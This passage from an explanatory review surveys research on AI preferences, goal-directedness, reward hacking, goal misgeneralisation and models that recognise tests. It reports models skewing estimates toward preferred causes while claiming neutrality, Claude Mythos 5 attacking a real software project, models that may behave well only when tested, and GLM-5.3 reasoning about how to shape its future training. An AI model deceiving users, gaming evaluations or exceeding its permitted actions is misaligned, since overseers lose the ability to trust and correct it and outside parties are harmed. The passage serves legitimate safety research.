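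They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), choosing the numbers that best fitted the formula

P(model chooses x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the parrot has an average utility of 2, a rival outcome has 1, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the parrot with probability Φ(1), or about 84%.

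The fitted numbers predicted new comparisons better for larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle like the one that cost the dean's candidate her money. Choosing at random within each pair would produce cycles in 25% of triples.

More capable models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, even when they had to supply the probabilities themselves. For example, the team compared a party's election victory with victories by its individual candidates. In another test, the models answered open questions, such as which one painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time, so the utilities were a useful but far from complete guide to open answers.

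Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The same model might deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked directly.

GPT-4o's choices about money over time were orderly, but not those of a consistent planner. It discounted later sums along a hyperbolic curve, as people often do. Suppose an agent values a sum due in n months by dividing it by 1 + n/10. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,150 in two months, which it values at only $958. But if both payments are a year further off, it prefers the $1,150, which it now values at $479, to the $1,000, which it values at $455. Once the year has passed, it will switch to the $1,000.

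### A stricter test of order

Philosophers have objected that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, much as Shah objected that any behaviour maximises something. A better test is whether a model's preferences extend sensibly to new cases. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) reasoned that if a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B.

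They took outcomes from the earlier experiment and wrote seven versions of each, differing in one property and ordered from worst to best. They discarded any of these "ladders" whose order another AI model disputed, which left 100. They then compared every rung with each of 30 fixed statements 20 times. Each combination of a ladder and a statement gave a curve of seven win rates, which should never fall from one rung to the next. A curve fails even if it only dips from 50% to 48%.

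On average, 59.5% of curves passed. When the models compared two rungs directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time, so misunderstanding the ladders does not explain the failures. This pass rate is compatible with a very low rate of cycles, because one dip in a curve's six steps is enough to fail it. If each step independently had a 92% chance of being in order, only 61% of curves would pass.

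For six models, Ajayi and colleagues ran the test both with and without written reasoning before the answer. They also counted the curves with a statistically clear upward trend.

| Model | Curves in order, without reasoning | Curves in order, with reasoning | Clear upward trend, without reasoning | Clear upward trend, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
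| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning greatly improved the scores of all three sizes of GPT-5.4 but lowered GLM-4.5's. In every model, it reduced the share of curves with a clear upward trend, probably because it made more of the curves flat. A flat curve passes the test because it never falls, and Opus, which had the highest score, also had notably flat average curves. Flatness can be sensible, since a cure for a disease may be better than every version of some minor benefit. But some of the improvement may come from models responding less to the differences between rungs.

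Larger models did not always have more orderly preferences. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1, with only 8 billion parameters, scored 60.0%, slightly above GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's output, may make preferences more consistent, but they did not test this.

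The share of curves that were in order also varied by subject. Among models using reasoning, it was 89% for life and species but 39% for personal freedom. People write conflicting things about freedom and religion, and the models may have learned those conflicts.

### Tests of the economic axioms

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested how twelve models choose between investments. One option might offer an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another an expected return of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The models had to reply immediately with the letter of their choice.

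A language model chooses each word or symbol by scoring everything in its vocabulary and converting the scores into probabilities. It uses the formula for noisy-rational choice, with the scores in place of values and the reciprocal of the model's "temperature" setting in place of β. In open models, researchers can read these scores directly, whereas they have to infer a person's values from choices. The shared formula doesn't show that a model has preferences, because it applies to every word the model writes, even "the". Buchanan and Foster therefore checked whether the scores behaved as stable preferences would.

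The models behaved like utility maximisers in several ways. They almost always ranked assets consistently, preferred higher returns and lower risk, and responded smoothly to small changes. But moving an option to another place on the list could change its score, and adding a third, clearly worse asset could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two.

Such shifts matter most when two options are nearly equal. At a temperature of 1, an option that scores 2 points higher than another has an 88% chance of being chosen over it. If an irrelevant third option reduces the gap by 0.5, the chance is still 82%. But if the gap was only 0.3, the same change lowers the chance from 57% to 45%, so the preference reverses.

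All twelve models were risk averse, but the degree varied between developers, so a client's portfolio could depend on whose model managed it. Buchanan and Foster also trained an open model towards target levels of risk tolerance, and its choices closely matched them.

Tak and colleagues tested whether AI models satisfy the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Across several model families, models that reasoned before answering did so more often than models that didn't. Without being told to maximise profit, Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, nearly always chose the option with the higher expected payoff. For example, it would take a 10% chance of $100 over a certain $5.

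This model was close to risk-neutral, whereas all of Buchanan and Foster's models were risk-averse. The tasks differed, and so did the models' opportunity to reason before answering. A model that writes out its reasoning can calculate the expected payoffs, while one that must answer immediately relies on its first association. If this explains the difference, the attitude to risk that a study measures depends on both the model and how it is questioned, and may not carry over to the same model working as an agent.

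Even the reasoning models departed from standard theory when they did not know the odds. Given a choice between a bet with a known 50% chance of winning and one with an unknown chance, they nearly always chose the known one. A Bayesian who considered all chances equally likely would be indifferent. An infra-Bayesian agent, which judges the unknown bet by its worst case, would make the same choice as the models, though nobody designed the models to reason that way.

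The models' choices were also easy to disturb. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to feel afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. Adding a "fear" signal to its internal activity had a milder effect, closer to how fear affects people.

### Choices that depend on the description

Ordinary changes of wording can affect models' choices as much as emotions do. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), models chose between standard and premium versions of products. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the prompt associated the purchase with pleasure instead of practical use. Describing the purchase as a special treat instead of a normal one increased premium choices by 248%, and paying with a gift card instead of a current account increased them by 36%.

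Some of this is rational. A special treat is a different purchase from a routine one, just as a few days in Paris differ from a pointless flight there and back. The distinction is harder to justify for a gift card that its owner could spend equally well on other things, but people make it too.

Experiments on sharing money gave similar results. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), economists working with the US Federal Reserve, found that most models split money equally in simple allocation games. The models appeared to be more averse to inequality than people in similar experiments. But when the economists hid the social context, the models moved towards maximising their own payoff. A utility function might describe either set of choices well, but each set would need a different function.

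### Do beliefs and preferences come apart?

Decision theory treats beliefs and preferences as separate. A doctor who learns that a disease is more likely than she thought may change her diagnosis, but this doesn't change how much she cares about missing a case. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tested whether this separation holds for language models. They gave each model patients' details and asked for the probability of a disease. In a separate conversation, they asked the same model to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision.

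The team then looked for the penalties that best explained these decisions. Suppose a false alarm has a penalty of 1, a missed case 5 and a deferral 0.5. At a 30% chance of disease, the expected penalty is 0.7 for diagnosing it and 1.5 for ruling it out, so deferring is best. At 60%, the expected penalty for diagnosing falls to 0.4, so diagnosing is best. The team can therefore infer how each model weighs the errors from the probabilities at which its decisions switch.

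The fitted costs accounted for between 61% and 82% of decisions, depending on the model. This overstates how goal-directed the models were, because Yamin and colleagues fitted the costs to the same decisions, and because some models deferred almost every time, which is easy to explain with a low cost of deferral. When the researchers put the model's own probability estimate into the prompt, the figure rose to between 85% and 100%, and GPT-5 at high reasoning matched the rule every time.

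The models could not accurately describe their own priorities. When Yamin and colleagues asked them what costs they were using, the answers accounted for only 24% to 60% of decisions. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the stated costs accounted for 24% of decisions and the fitted costs for 82%. A model's decisions are therefore a better guide to how it weighs a missed disease than its own account.

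Beliefs and preferences were only partly separate. Giving a model a probability also made it act as if it had a stronger preference against deferring. Yamin and colleagues tried to predict how much the true probabilities would improve its decisions. When they assumed that its preferences stayed the same, the correlation between their predictions and the results was −0.26. It rose to 0.75 when they used preferences fitted to the new decisions. The rational-agent model still described each situation well, but it had to be refitted for the second one, which makes it much less useful for predicting behaviour not yet observed.

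### Do preferences make models work harder?

A model's preference matters more for safety if it influences what the model does when nobody asks about it. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models to compare 72 entities that might receive donations. The rankings were nearly the same whether the models compared the entities in pairs or listed them in order.

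These rankings strongly predicted the donation advice the models gave users, with correlations of at least 0.94 in every model. The models also refused more often to give advice when the question involved entities they ranked low, sometimes while claiming to be neutral.

The models' preferences had a much weaker effect on the quality of their work. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers in a reading test would win money for a particular entity. Two models scored slightly higher for entities they preferred, in one case 89.5% instead of 88.9%. A third tended the other way, and two showed no clear difference. The team found no effect on longer tasks that required web searches or computer security skills, although these tests were too small to detect a slight effect.

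Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, designed a more direct test of motivation. They first fitted utilities to seven models' choices about saving people of various religions and nationalities, saving animals, and adopting policies. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* explains that some rankings were intuitive, such as elephants above cockroaches, but that the models also valued people from sub-Saharan Africa far above western Europeans, and atheists and Muslims far above Christians.

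The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts into English. Each prompt said that a sponsor would fund some outcome if the work won a competition. A model did each task twice, once for an outcome it ranked high and once for one it ranked low. A panel of AI judges that could not see the outcomes picked the better of the two pieces.

If the preferences had motivated the models, the work for preferred outcomes should have won clearly more than half the time. It won 51.2% of the time, with a confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%, which is consistent with only a small effect, if any. By contrast, work done with a plain appeal for effort in the prompt won 76.8% of the time against work done with the same prompt without it. Work from a model told it was "world-class" won 61.2% of the time against work from a model told it was "skilled".

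Zhou and Ackerman checked several other explanations. Larger differences in utility did not produce larger differences in quality, and even the prospect of saving a thousand lives didn't lead to better work than a prompt with nothing at stake. The models were not already doing their best, since the appeal for effort improved their work. Letting them reason before writing essays made no difference.

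This is good evidence that a utility fitted to choices between two options need not work like a desire. It doesn't show that models are indifferent to what their work is for. When Zhou and Ackerman offered to fund a harmful cause, the models' work won only 40.5% of comparisons with their work for no stated cause, even after outright refusals were removed. Developers train models to help with most requests and to avoid harm, and this training may affect effort more than a ranking of nationalities does.

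### When the answer is itself the choice

Preferences can also affect work that is supposed to be neutral. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models gave estimates that favoured the good cause.

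In one case, a bet would help a good cause only if Claude Opus 4.6 gave an answer below 40 million. Its first calculation gave 54 million. It repeatedly wrote that it would ignore the bet, but it kept revising its assumptions, which gave 48 million, then 41 million, and it finally answered 36 million. An open Qwen model was also biased, but its reasoning explicitly included the aim of helping the good cause.

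Newer models showed similar biases in more realistic settings. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was considering an investment in Anthropic, its developer, than when the company was OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias towards their developer. Betley and colleagues point out that GPT models may have weaker preferences of this kind, rather than being better at setting them aside.

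These results fit the donation advice better than the writing competition. A model can bring about the outcome it prefers directly by slightly changing an estimate or recommendation, and often there is no clearly correct answer to constrain it. In the competition, a model had to produce better work for a distant reward that depended on winning. But this difference may not hold generally, since Betley and colleagues found in an exploratory experiment that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most advanced models because of the cost, so their result may not hold for those.

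Games offer another way to compare stated preferences with actions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict how the models would play the final round of several games, when there were no future moves to consider. The predictions and the models' play differed most consistently in how much money the models earned for themselves. The mismatch in their partners' earnings and in the environment varied by game and model.

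### Measuring goal-directedness

Researchers have also tried to measure goal-directedness without asking about preferences. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, started from the idea that a system is goal-directed if a goal explains its behaviour well. They avoided Shah's objection by comparing the probability of the observed behaviour under two methods of generating it. The first is to pick a way of behaving at random. The second is to pick a reward function at random and behave nearly optimally for it. Their measure is the second probability divided by the first.

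A toy world with ten states and four actions in each has 4^10, or about a million, fixed rules for choosing actions, so the chance of picking a particular rule at random is about one in a million. If one random reward function in a thousand leads to that rule, its score is about 1,000. A rule that is optimal only for very unusual rewards gets a low score, even though some reward function fits it perfectly.

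Nobody can calculate these probabilities for a large system, so Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to estimate them. In toy worlds, it could often tell optimised from random behaviour. Agents following the rules it rated as more goal-directed stayed in the same state less often and moved more often to states with many exits. Other researchers have linked these tendencies to seeking power, since an agent with more options can pursue more goals.

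Xu and Rivera also tried the method on the language model Llama-2-7B. They trained some versions on every word of their examples and others on only one or ten, to roughly mimic common and rare rewards. A classifier could use the models' internal activity to tell these versions apart, even on a different set of mathematical problems. This shows that the classifier could detect how a model had been trained, but further evidence is needed to show that models trained on fewer words were more goal-directed.

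### Are models' errors systematic?

A model that pursues a wrong goal should make errors that consistently favour that goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) looked for this consistency by splitting errors into bias and variance, a standard method in statistical learning theory. Statisticians usually apply it to many models trained on different samples, but Hägele and colleagues gave one model the same task many times.

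Suppose a firm repeatedly asks an AI assistant to order ten boxes of paper. If the assistant always orders 13, its bias is 3 and its average squared error is 9, all of it due to bias. If it orders 7 half the time and 13 the other half, its average order is right but its average squared error is still 9, all of it due to variance. If it orders 11 half the time and 15 the other half, its average order is 13, so the squared bias is 9 and the variance is 4. The assistant's error-incoherence is the share of its average squared error that comes from variance, which in this last case is 4/13, or 31%. This differs from a lack of preference coherence, because an agent with perfectly consistent preferences could still make random slips.

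The team applied this idea to science and general knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about a model's attitudes to safety. For software repairs, they looked at which automatic tests the model's code passed on each attempt. They usually sampled at least 30 attempts per question from the frontier models Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, and from open Qwen3 models.

Error-incoherence rose with the length of reasoning and the number of actions. Longer tasks are usually harder, so the team also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy.

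Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, but size had mixed effects on the share of errors that came from variance. That share fell on easy questions and stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues describe the rise as noisy. They also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

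Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on difficult tasks may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. One remedy is to average several independent attempts, which divides the variance by the number of attempts. With four attempts, the variance of the assistant that orders 11 or 15 boxes falls from 4 to 1, and its error-incoherence falls from 31% to 10%. It still orders three boxes too many on average, because averaging does not reduce bias. An agent cannot average its attempts in this way once it has sent a payment or deleted a file.

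Nearly all the tasks had a known right answer, and the team thinks the models' training objectives matched what people wanted in these cases. They warn that where the objective is wrong, bias could come to dominate, because a more capable model would follow that objective more exactly. The experiment therefore gives little reassurance about goals that developers reward by mistake. It also used models from 2025, and some questions that were hard for them would be easy for later models.

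A high share of variance doesn't rule out a harmful purpose, either. Suppose a coding agent sabotages one attempt in ten at random and does the rest properly. If sabotage counts as 1 and sound work as 0, its average is 0.1, its squared bias is 0.01 and its variance is 0.09. Its error-incoherence is therefore 90%, although all its errors are deliberate. If the agent instead always sabotaged one particular kind of program and no other, the measure would show pure bias on those programs, but only if the testers had included them.

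## Do learning guarantees cover the failures that matter?

A coding agent that sabotages only one kind of program will pass every test that leaves out that kind. Statistical learning theory can't rule out such an agent, because its usual guarantees depend on three conditions:

- The test cases come from the same source as the cases the system will meet in use.
- A low average loss is good enough, and no single case can cost more than some fixed amount.
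- The system behaves in the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

Theorists state the conditions about the source of cases and the size of losses. They seldom mention the condition about testing, because a mail filter can't distinguish a test from ordinary use, although today's language models often can.

### Ruling out a rare disaster

Suppose a company wants to be 95% confident that its system causes a disaster in fewer than one in a million cases. If the true rate were exactly one in a million, the chance of getting through n trials without a disaster would be 0.999999^n. This falls to 5% at about three million trials, so the company needs that many without a disaster. If one disaster occurs, it needs about 4.7 million trials in total. A target of one in a billion would take about three billion trials without a disaster.

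Even a system that passes might not be safe enough. If it handles 100 million requests a day and fails slightly less than once per million, it will cause almost a hundred disasters a day. The calculation also assumes that the testers notice every disaster. If they miss half, they need six million trials. A company might manage that many trials with short answers to written questions, but it could hardly do so with tasks that each take a week.

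An average loss can also hide the difference between a nuisance and a catastrophe. Suppose one system makes a $1 mistake in 1% of cases, while another makes no small mistakes but does $1 billion of damage once in a billion cases. Their true average losses are one cent and one dollar per case. In a test of a million cases, the second system has a 99.9% chance of a perfect record, while the first loses about $10,000. Most learning theorems put losses on a scale from 0 to 1. If the billion-dollar disaster counts as 1, an estimate of the average that is accurate to within 0.01 could still be off by as much as $10 million per case.

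UK AISI wants theorems that relate an adversary's power to the severity of the worst resulting mistake, which might range from a typo in a hospital discharge note to a hundredfold overdose. It says it knows of no earlier work on this question.

### When the coin moves

All these figures assume that future cases resemble the tests. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the best-known example of what can go wrong when they don't. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still handled the obstacles well but usually ignored the coin and ran to the far right.

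The agent had learned to play well for the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contrasts this with capability misgeneralisation, in which a system becomes incompetent in new situations. The difference affects the remedy. If a system plans by predicting the results of its actions, better predictions should make it more competent in new situations, but if it has the wrong goal, they will help it reach that goal.

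Training on more varied levels can help. In CoinRun, putting the coin somewhere else in 2% of the training levels was enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when such levels are rarer. In one of its games, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, and the cheese is usually in the top left corner.

Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels, and the maximum reward in any level is 1. A mouse that always runs to the corner then averages at most 0.01 less than the best possible reward. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may produce this mouse, which could earn nothing if the cheese is never in the corner after release. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In their experiments, ordinary training produced agents with the wrong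 goal until levels where the right and wrong goals call for different behavior made up about 10% of training levels in two games, and about 1% in a third.

Their remedy is minimax regret, a training objective that Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. A second program chooses the training levels, looking for those where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible score. A mouse that ignores the cheese falls short whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so the program chooses more of those levels. If training gets within 0.01 of the best possible result by this measure, the mouse will fall at most 0.01 short on average in any later mixture of the same levels. The guarantee still holds when the distribution changes because it covers the worst case, and it comes from decision theory as much as from learning theory.

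In practice, the method worked better than ordinary training in most cases. The strongest version, which could edit levels and was given the best possible score in each, worked in all three games even when only one training level in 100,000 was informative. But when it had to estimate the best possible score, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complex game. The theorem also covers only levels that the second program can generate, and requires the reward to be correct in each one.

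### Small errors in a learned reward

Developers of language models often have no correct reward, so they train a reward model on people's judgements. A reward model can be very accurate on average and still lead to very bad results. Suppose a language model gives each of 1,000 answers equally often. The reward model scores 999 of them correctly, and the best of these gets 0.9. It gives the remaining answer a score of 1, but the correct score is 0. The reward model's average error is only 0.001. A system that maximises the learned reward will give that wrongly scored answer every time, so its regret, the amount of true reward it loses by not giving the best answer, is 0.9.

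Optimisation itself causes a distribution shift. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), strong optimisation pushes a system towards kinds of answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the reward model's scores are least reliable.

Developers therefore usually penalise a system for moving away from the original model. They measure the distance with a quantity called KL divergence, which is zero when the two models give every answer equally often. An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows why this helps:

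| Answer | How often the original model gives it | True quality | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The original model's average quality is 0.74, and the reward has a correlation of 0.88 with quality across its answers. Yet a system that maximises the reward alone always gives answer C, and its quality drops to 0.40. A system that optimises less strongly, by maximising the reward minus 0.05 times the divergence, gives answer A 89% of the time, and its average quality rises to 0.86.

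Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls only slowly as its size grows. Suppose the original model gives a worthless answer one time in a billion, and the reward model overrates that answer by a million points. A system that gives it one time in a thousand raises its average reward by 1,000 points. Its divergence from the original is only about 0.013, and its other answers are no better than before. In general, when errors are heavy-tailed, some systems can earn arbitrarily high reward with arbitrarily little divergence, yet be no more useful than the original model.

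If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, relaxing the penalty makes quality rise without limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found their scores consistent with light tails. But they doubt that real errors are unrelated to quality, and they think future reward models may have heavier tails. Capping the reward would prevent the catastrophe they describe. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds that as errors become heavier-tailed, further optimisation becomes first useless, then harmful.

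More data also helps less than one might hope. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model a developer who has M comparisons between answers and allows a divergence of K. The average gain in true quality is at most

σ √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

where σ is the standard deviation of quality among answers and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. Even if every answer is relevant, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9σ and a million allow 5.4σ. Once K exceeds the logarithm, optimising harder cannot raise this limit and may make things worse. In experiments with language models, a formula of this form accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in results.

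*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model whose answers gained citations, legal jargon and an average of 86 words as training raised its reward. On 320 questions kept out of training, the model got 141 wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. On a smaller test, accuracy had already fallen from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45, while the logged divergence was still below 0.01, so a limit on divergence would have had to be very tight to prevent the drop. An ordinary test on held-out questions revealed the problem because the questions had known answers.

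### Why deep networks generalise at all

For large networks, learning theory's classical bounds were usually vacuous even for familiar cases, meaning they guaranteed only that the error was at most 100%. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed why no simple repair would work. They gave 50,000 training photographs random labels from ten categories, and standard networks still learned every label. Such a network has no training error but is wrong on about 90% of new photographs, while the same design does well when trained on correct labels. An error bound that holds for every rule the design can express must also hold for the network trained on random labels, so it can't be much below 90%.

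Newer bounds depend on which rule the network has learned. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, survey this work and describe a bound for models that learn several tasks. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error exceeds the training error by at most

√( (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2N )

where N is the total number of examples and L is the number of bits needed to describe the models after compression. Take ten million weights of 32 bits each and 100 million examples. Without compression, the bound is 1.05, which is vacuous. If the models compress to a million bits, it is 0.06. The formula also gives the right verdict on random labels. They have no pattern to exploit, so 50,000 of them take at least 166,000 bits to describe, and the bound is again above 1.

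This explains how a huge network can generalise if training leads to something compressible. It is less clear why training does so. Abram Demski suggests that a large network acts like a mixture of many small models, and that training removes those that fit the data badly.

Singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, offers another account. Many settings of a network's weights produce the same predictions. The theory gives each solution a learning coefficient, λ, which is smaller when more of the nearby settings work almost as well. With n examples, a Bayesian learner favours the solution with the lowest value of

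n × (average loss) + λ ln n

Suppose a simple solution has an average loss of 0.10 and a learning coefficient of 5, while a complex one has a loss of 0.09 and a coefficient of 50. With 10,000 examples, the learner prefers the simple solution because it has the lower score, 1,046 against 1,361. With 100,000, it prefers the complex one, which scores 9,576 against 10,058. The preference switches at around 48,600 examples. A network might therefore change suddenly from one solution to another while its loss hardly changes, and the new solution might behave differently in unfamiliar situations. UK AISI lists as an open problem whether researchers can use learning coefficients to predict changes in a model's honesty. The answer is not obvious because the theory describes an ideal Bayesian learner, and engineers train networks by other means.

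None of this removes the requirement that new cases resemble old ones. The classical theorems also require the data to be independent samples from a single source, and Gan and colleagues note that web text doesn't meet this condition.

### Models that recognise a test

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, December 2026) reports a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

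Suppose, as a worst case, that a model always behaves well when it suspects a test. Only the 4% of the three million clean trials in which it suspected nothing would be informative. Those 120,000 trials rule out only failure rates above about one in 40,000, a guarantee 25 times weaker than the original. If the model recognised every test, no number of trials would help, because a safe model and a dangerous one would produce identical records.

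But awareness of being tested may not change a model's behaviour, a distinction cheema (2026) draws in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during its behavioural audits, and in 43% of transcripts an AI judge linked signs of test awareness to a choice the model made. For three other recent Claude models, the figure was 32% to 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

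In July 2026, during a security test by the institute, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project whose maintainers had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

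Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because they were better trained or because they recognised the test. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model thinks it is in a simulation. This seems right, since the model may be wrong, as Mythos 5 was. Good behaviour under the same belief is much weaker evidence.

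### Would a model of rational agents have predicted this?

In 2014, the agent theorists Soares and Fallenstein argued that a capable system would have reason to deceive people who tried to correct it. If a system wants something and knows that training may change what it wants, it has a reason to behave well until training ends.

Højmark and Newman (2026), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, found a model doing some of the necessary reasoning in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. Reading transcripts of standard tests, they noticed that GLM-5.3 sometimes considered how its actions would affect future training, although nobody had asked it to and the tests didn't mention training. For example, it reasoned that a misaligned action might make similar actions more likely later. It seemed to believe that it was protecting the goals its developers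 intended, but a model could protect bad goals in the same way.

A rational-agent model also helps identify what testers should measure. Suppose an agent gains 1 by misbehaving in real use but loses 5 if it misbehaves in a test. It will behave well whenever it thinks the chance of a test is above one in six. If it can't tell tests from ordinary work, it will behave well in both, but if it can, it will behave well only in tests. The important figure is therefore how often a model suspects a test during ordinary work, which the 96% finding doesn't measure.

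The agent model is less helpful for predicting how often such reasoning occurs or which goals a model will have. GLM-5.3 reasoned this way only occasionally. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about rewards and grading during reinforcement learning. Mythos 5 also fits poorly with a theory that derives actions from stable beliefs, since its actions didn't match its answers about who would be harmed. Agent theory gave better warning of the danger, but researchers still need to study training to find out when a model will develop such reasoning.

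### Harder tests and learners that abstain

Learning theorists can respond by making tests harder. Designers can hold back whole requirements for testing, as well as examples, as in Aligned-PAC. This would expose the CoinRun agent if one of the held-back requirements involved a coin in an unusual place, but it would not expose a model that recognised every test.

Testers can also search for failures instead of waiting for them. If a search makes a certain failure 10,000 times as common as in ordinary use, a rate of one in a million becomes 1%, and 299 trials without a failure are enough for 95% confidence. But it is hard to know that the search does this for a kind of failure nobody has seen. UK AISI also cites evidence that training a model on the failures testers find may not carry over well to new cases and can reduce ordinary performance. One alternative is to disturb the model's internal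 activity directly, so that nobody has to write the input that would cause the failure. The institute also asks whether an AI system contains enough information for researchers to construct situations in which it would misbehave.

Another response is to let the system abstain. If it passes 1% of its cases to a competent person, and these include 99% of the cases it would get disastrously wrong, the rate of disasters falls a hundredfold. This works only if the system is unsure when it is about to fail. The CoinRun agent had no grounds for uncertainty, since it was good at reaching the end of the level. A learner that kept both "get the coin" and "go to the end" as possible goals, like Taylor's learner with its rival models, could detect that they conflicted once the coin moved.

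Abstaining also makes learning harder, because the system no longer answers the difficult cases it could learn most from. UK AISI asks for a method that lets a system abstain on unsafe cases while guaranteeing that its overseer learns as much as possible and that total regret stays limited.

### Demski's case for newer learning theory

Demski accepts many of the complaints about classical learning theory but thinks newer work avoids them. His main example is infra-Bayesianism, which uses partial hypotheses. He made this case to another alignment researcher, who had said that formal learning theory was unlikely to be relevant.

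The researcher based his complaint on the finding that a network which does well on real photographs can also memorise random labels. Any explanation of its success must therefore assume something about the data. He thought theorists were reluctant to make such assumptions and that infra-Bayesianism made no interesting one.

Demski replied that it does assume that useful partial descriptions exist. Simple rules at a small scale often lead to simple behaviour at a larger one, so a cook can predict when water will boil without following its molecules. We could have lived in a world where nobody could predict anything without modelling every particle. The assumption would also fail in a world that computed what the agent expected and did the opposite, but Demski is happy to assume that ours is not like that.

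The other researcher agreed that this was a reasonable assumption. He still thought the existing work had made little progress towards guarantees about a system's objectives, though it might eventually help. Demski did not claim that the work would lead to systems competitive with neural networks.

His argument works best against the requirements that the true hypothesis be available and that new cases come from the same distribution as old ones. It does less to address rare disasters, because a limit on total regret still allows one fatal mistake, and Kosoy's work on traps does not yet handle hypotheses that are only partly true.

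## What each approach has contributed to the design of AI systems

Dewey complained in 2017 that no complete theory of good reasoning had yet helped anyone with a real AI system. There are now more designs to evaluate. Some consist of theorems about simple games, and some have worked in small experiments. Of the designs below, only training from human feedback is in general use.

### Optimising less

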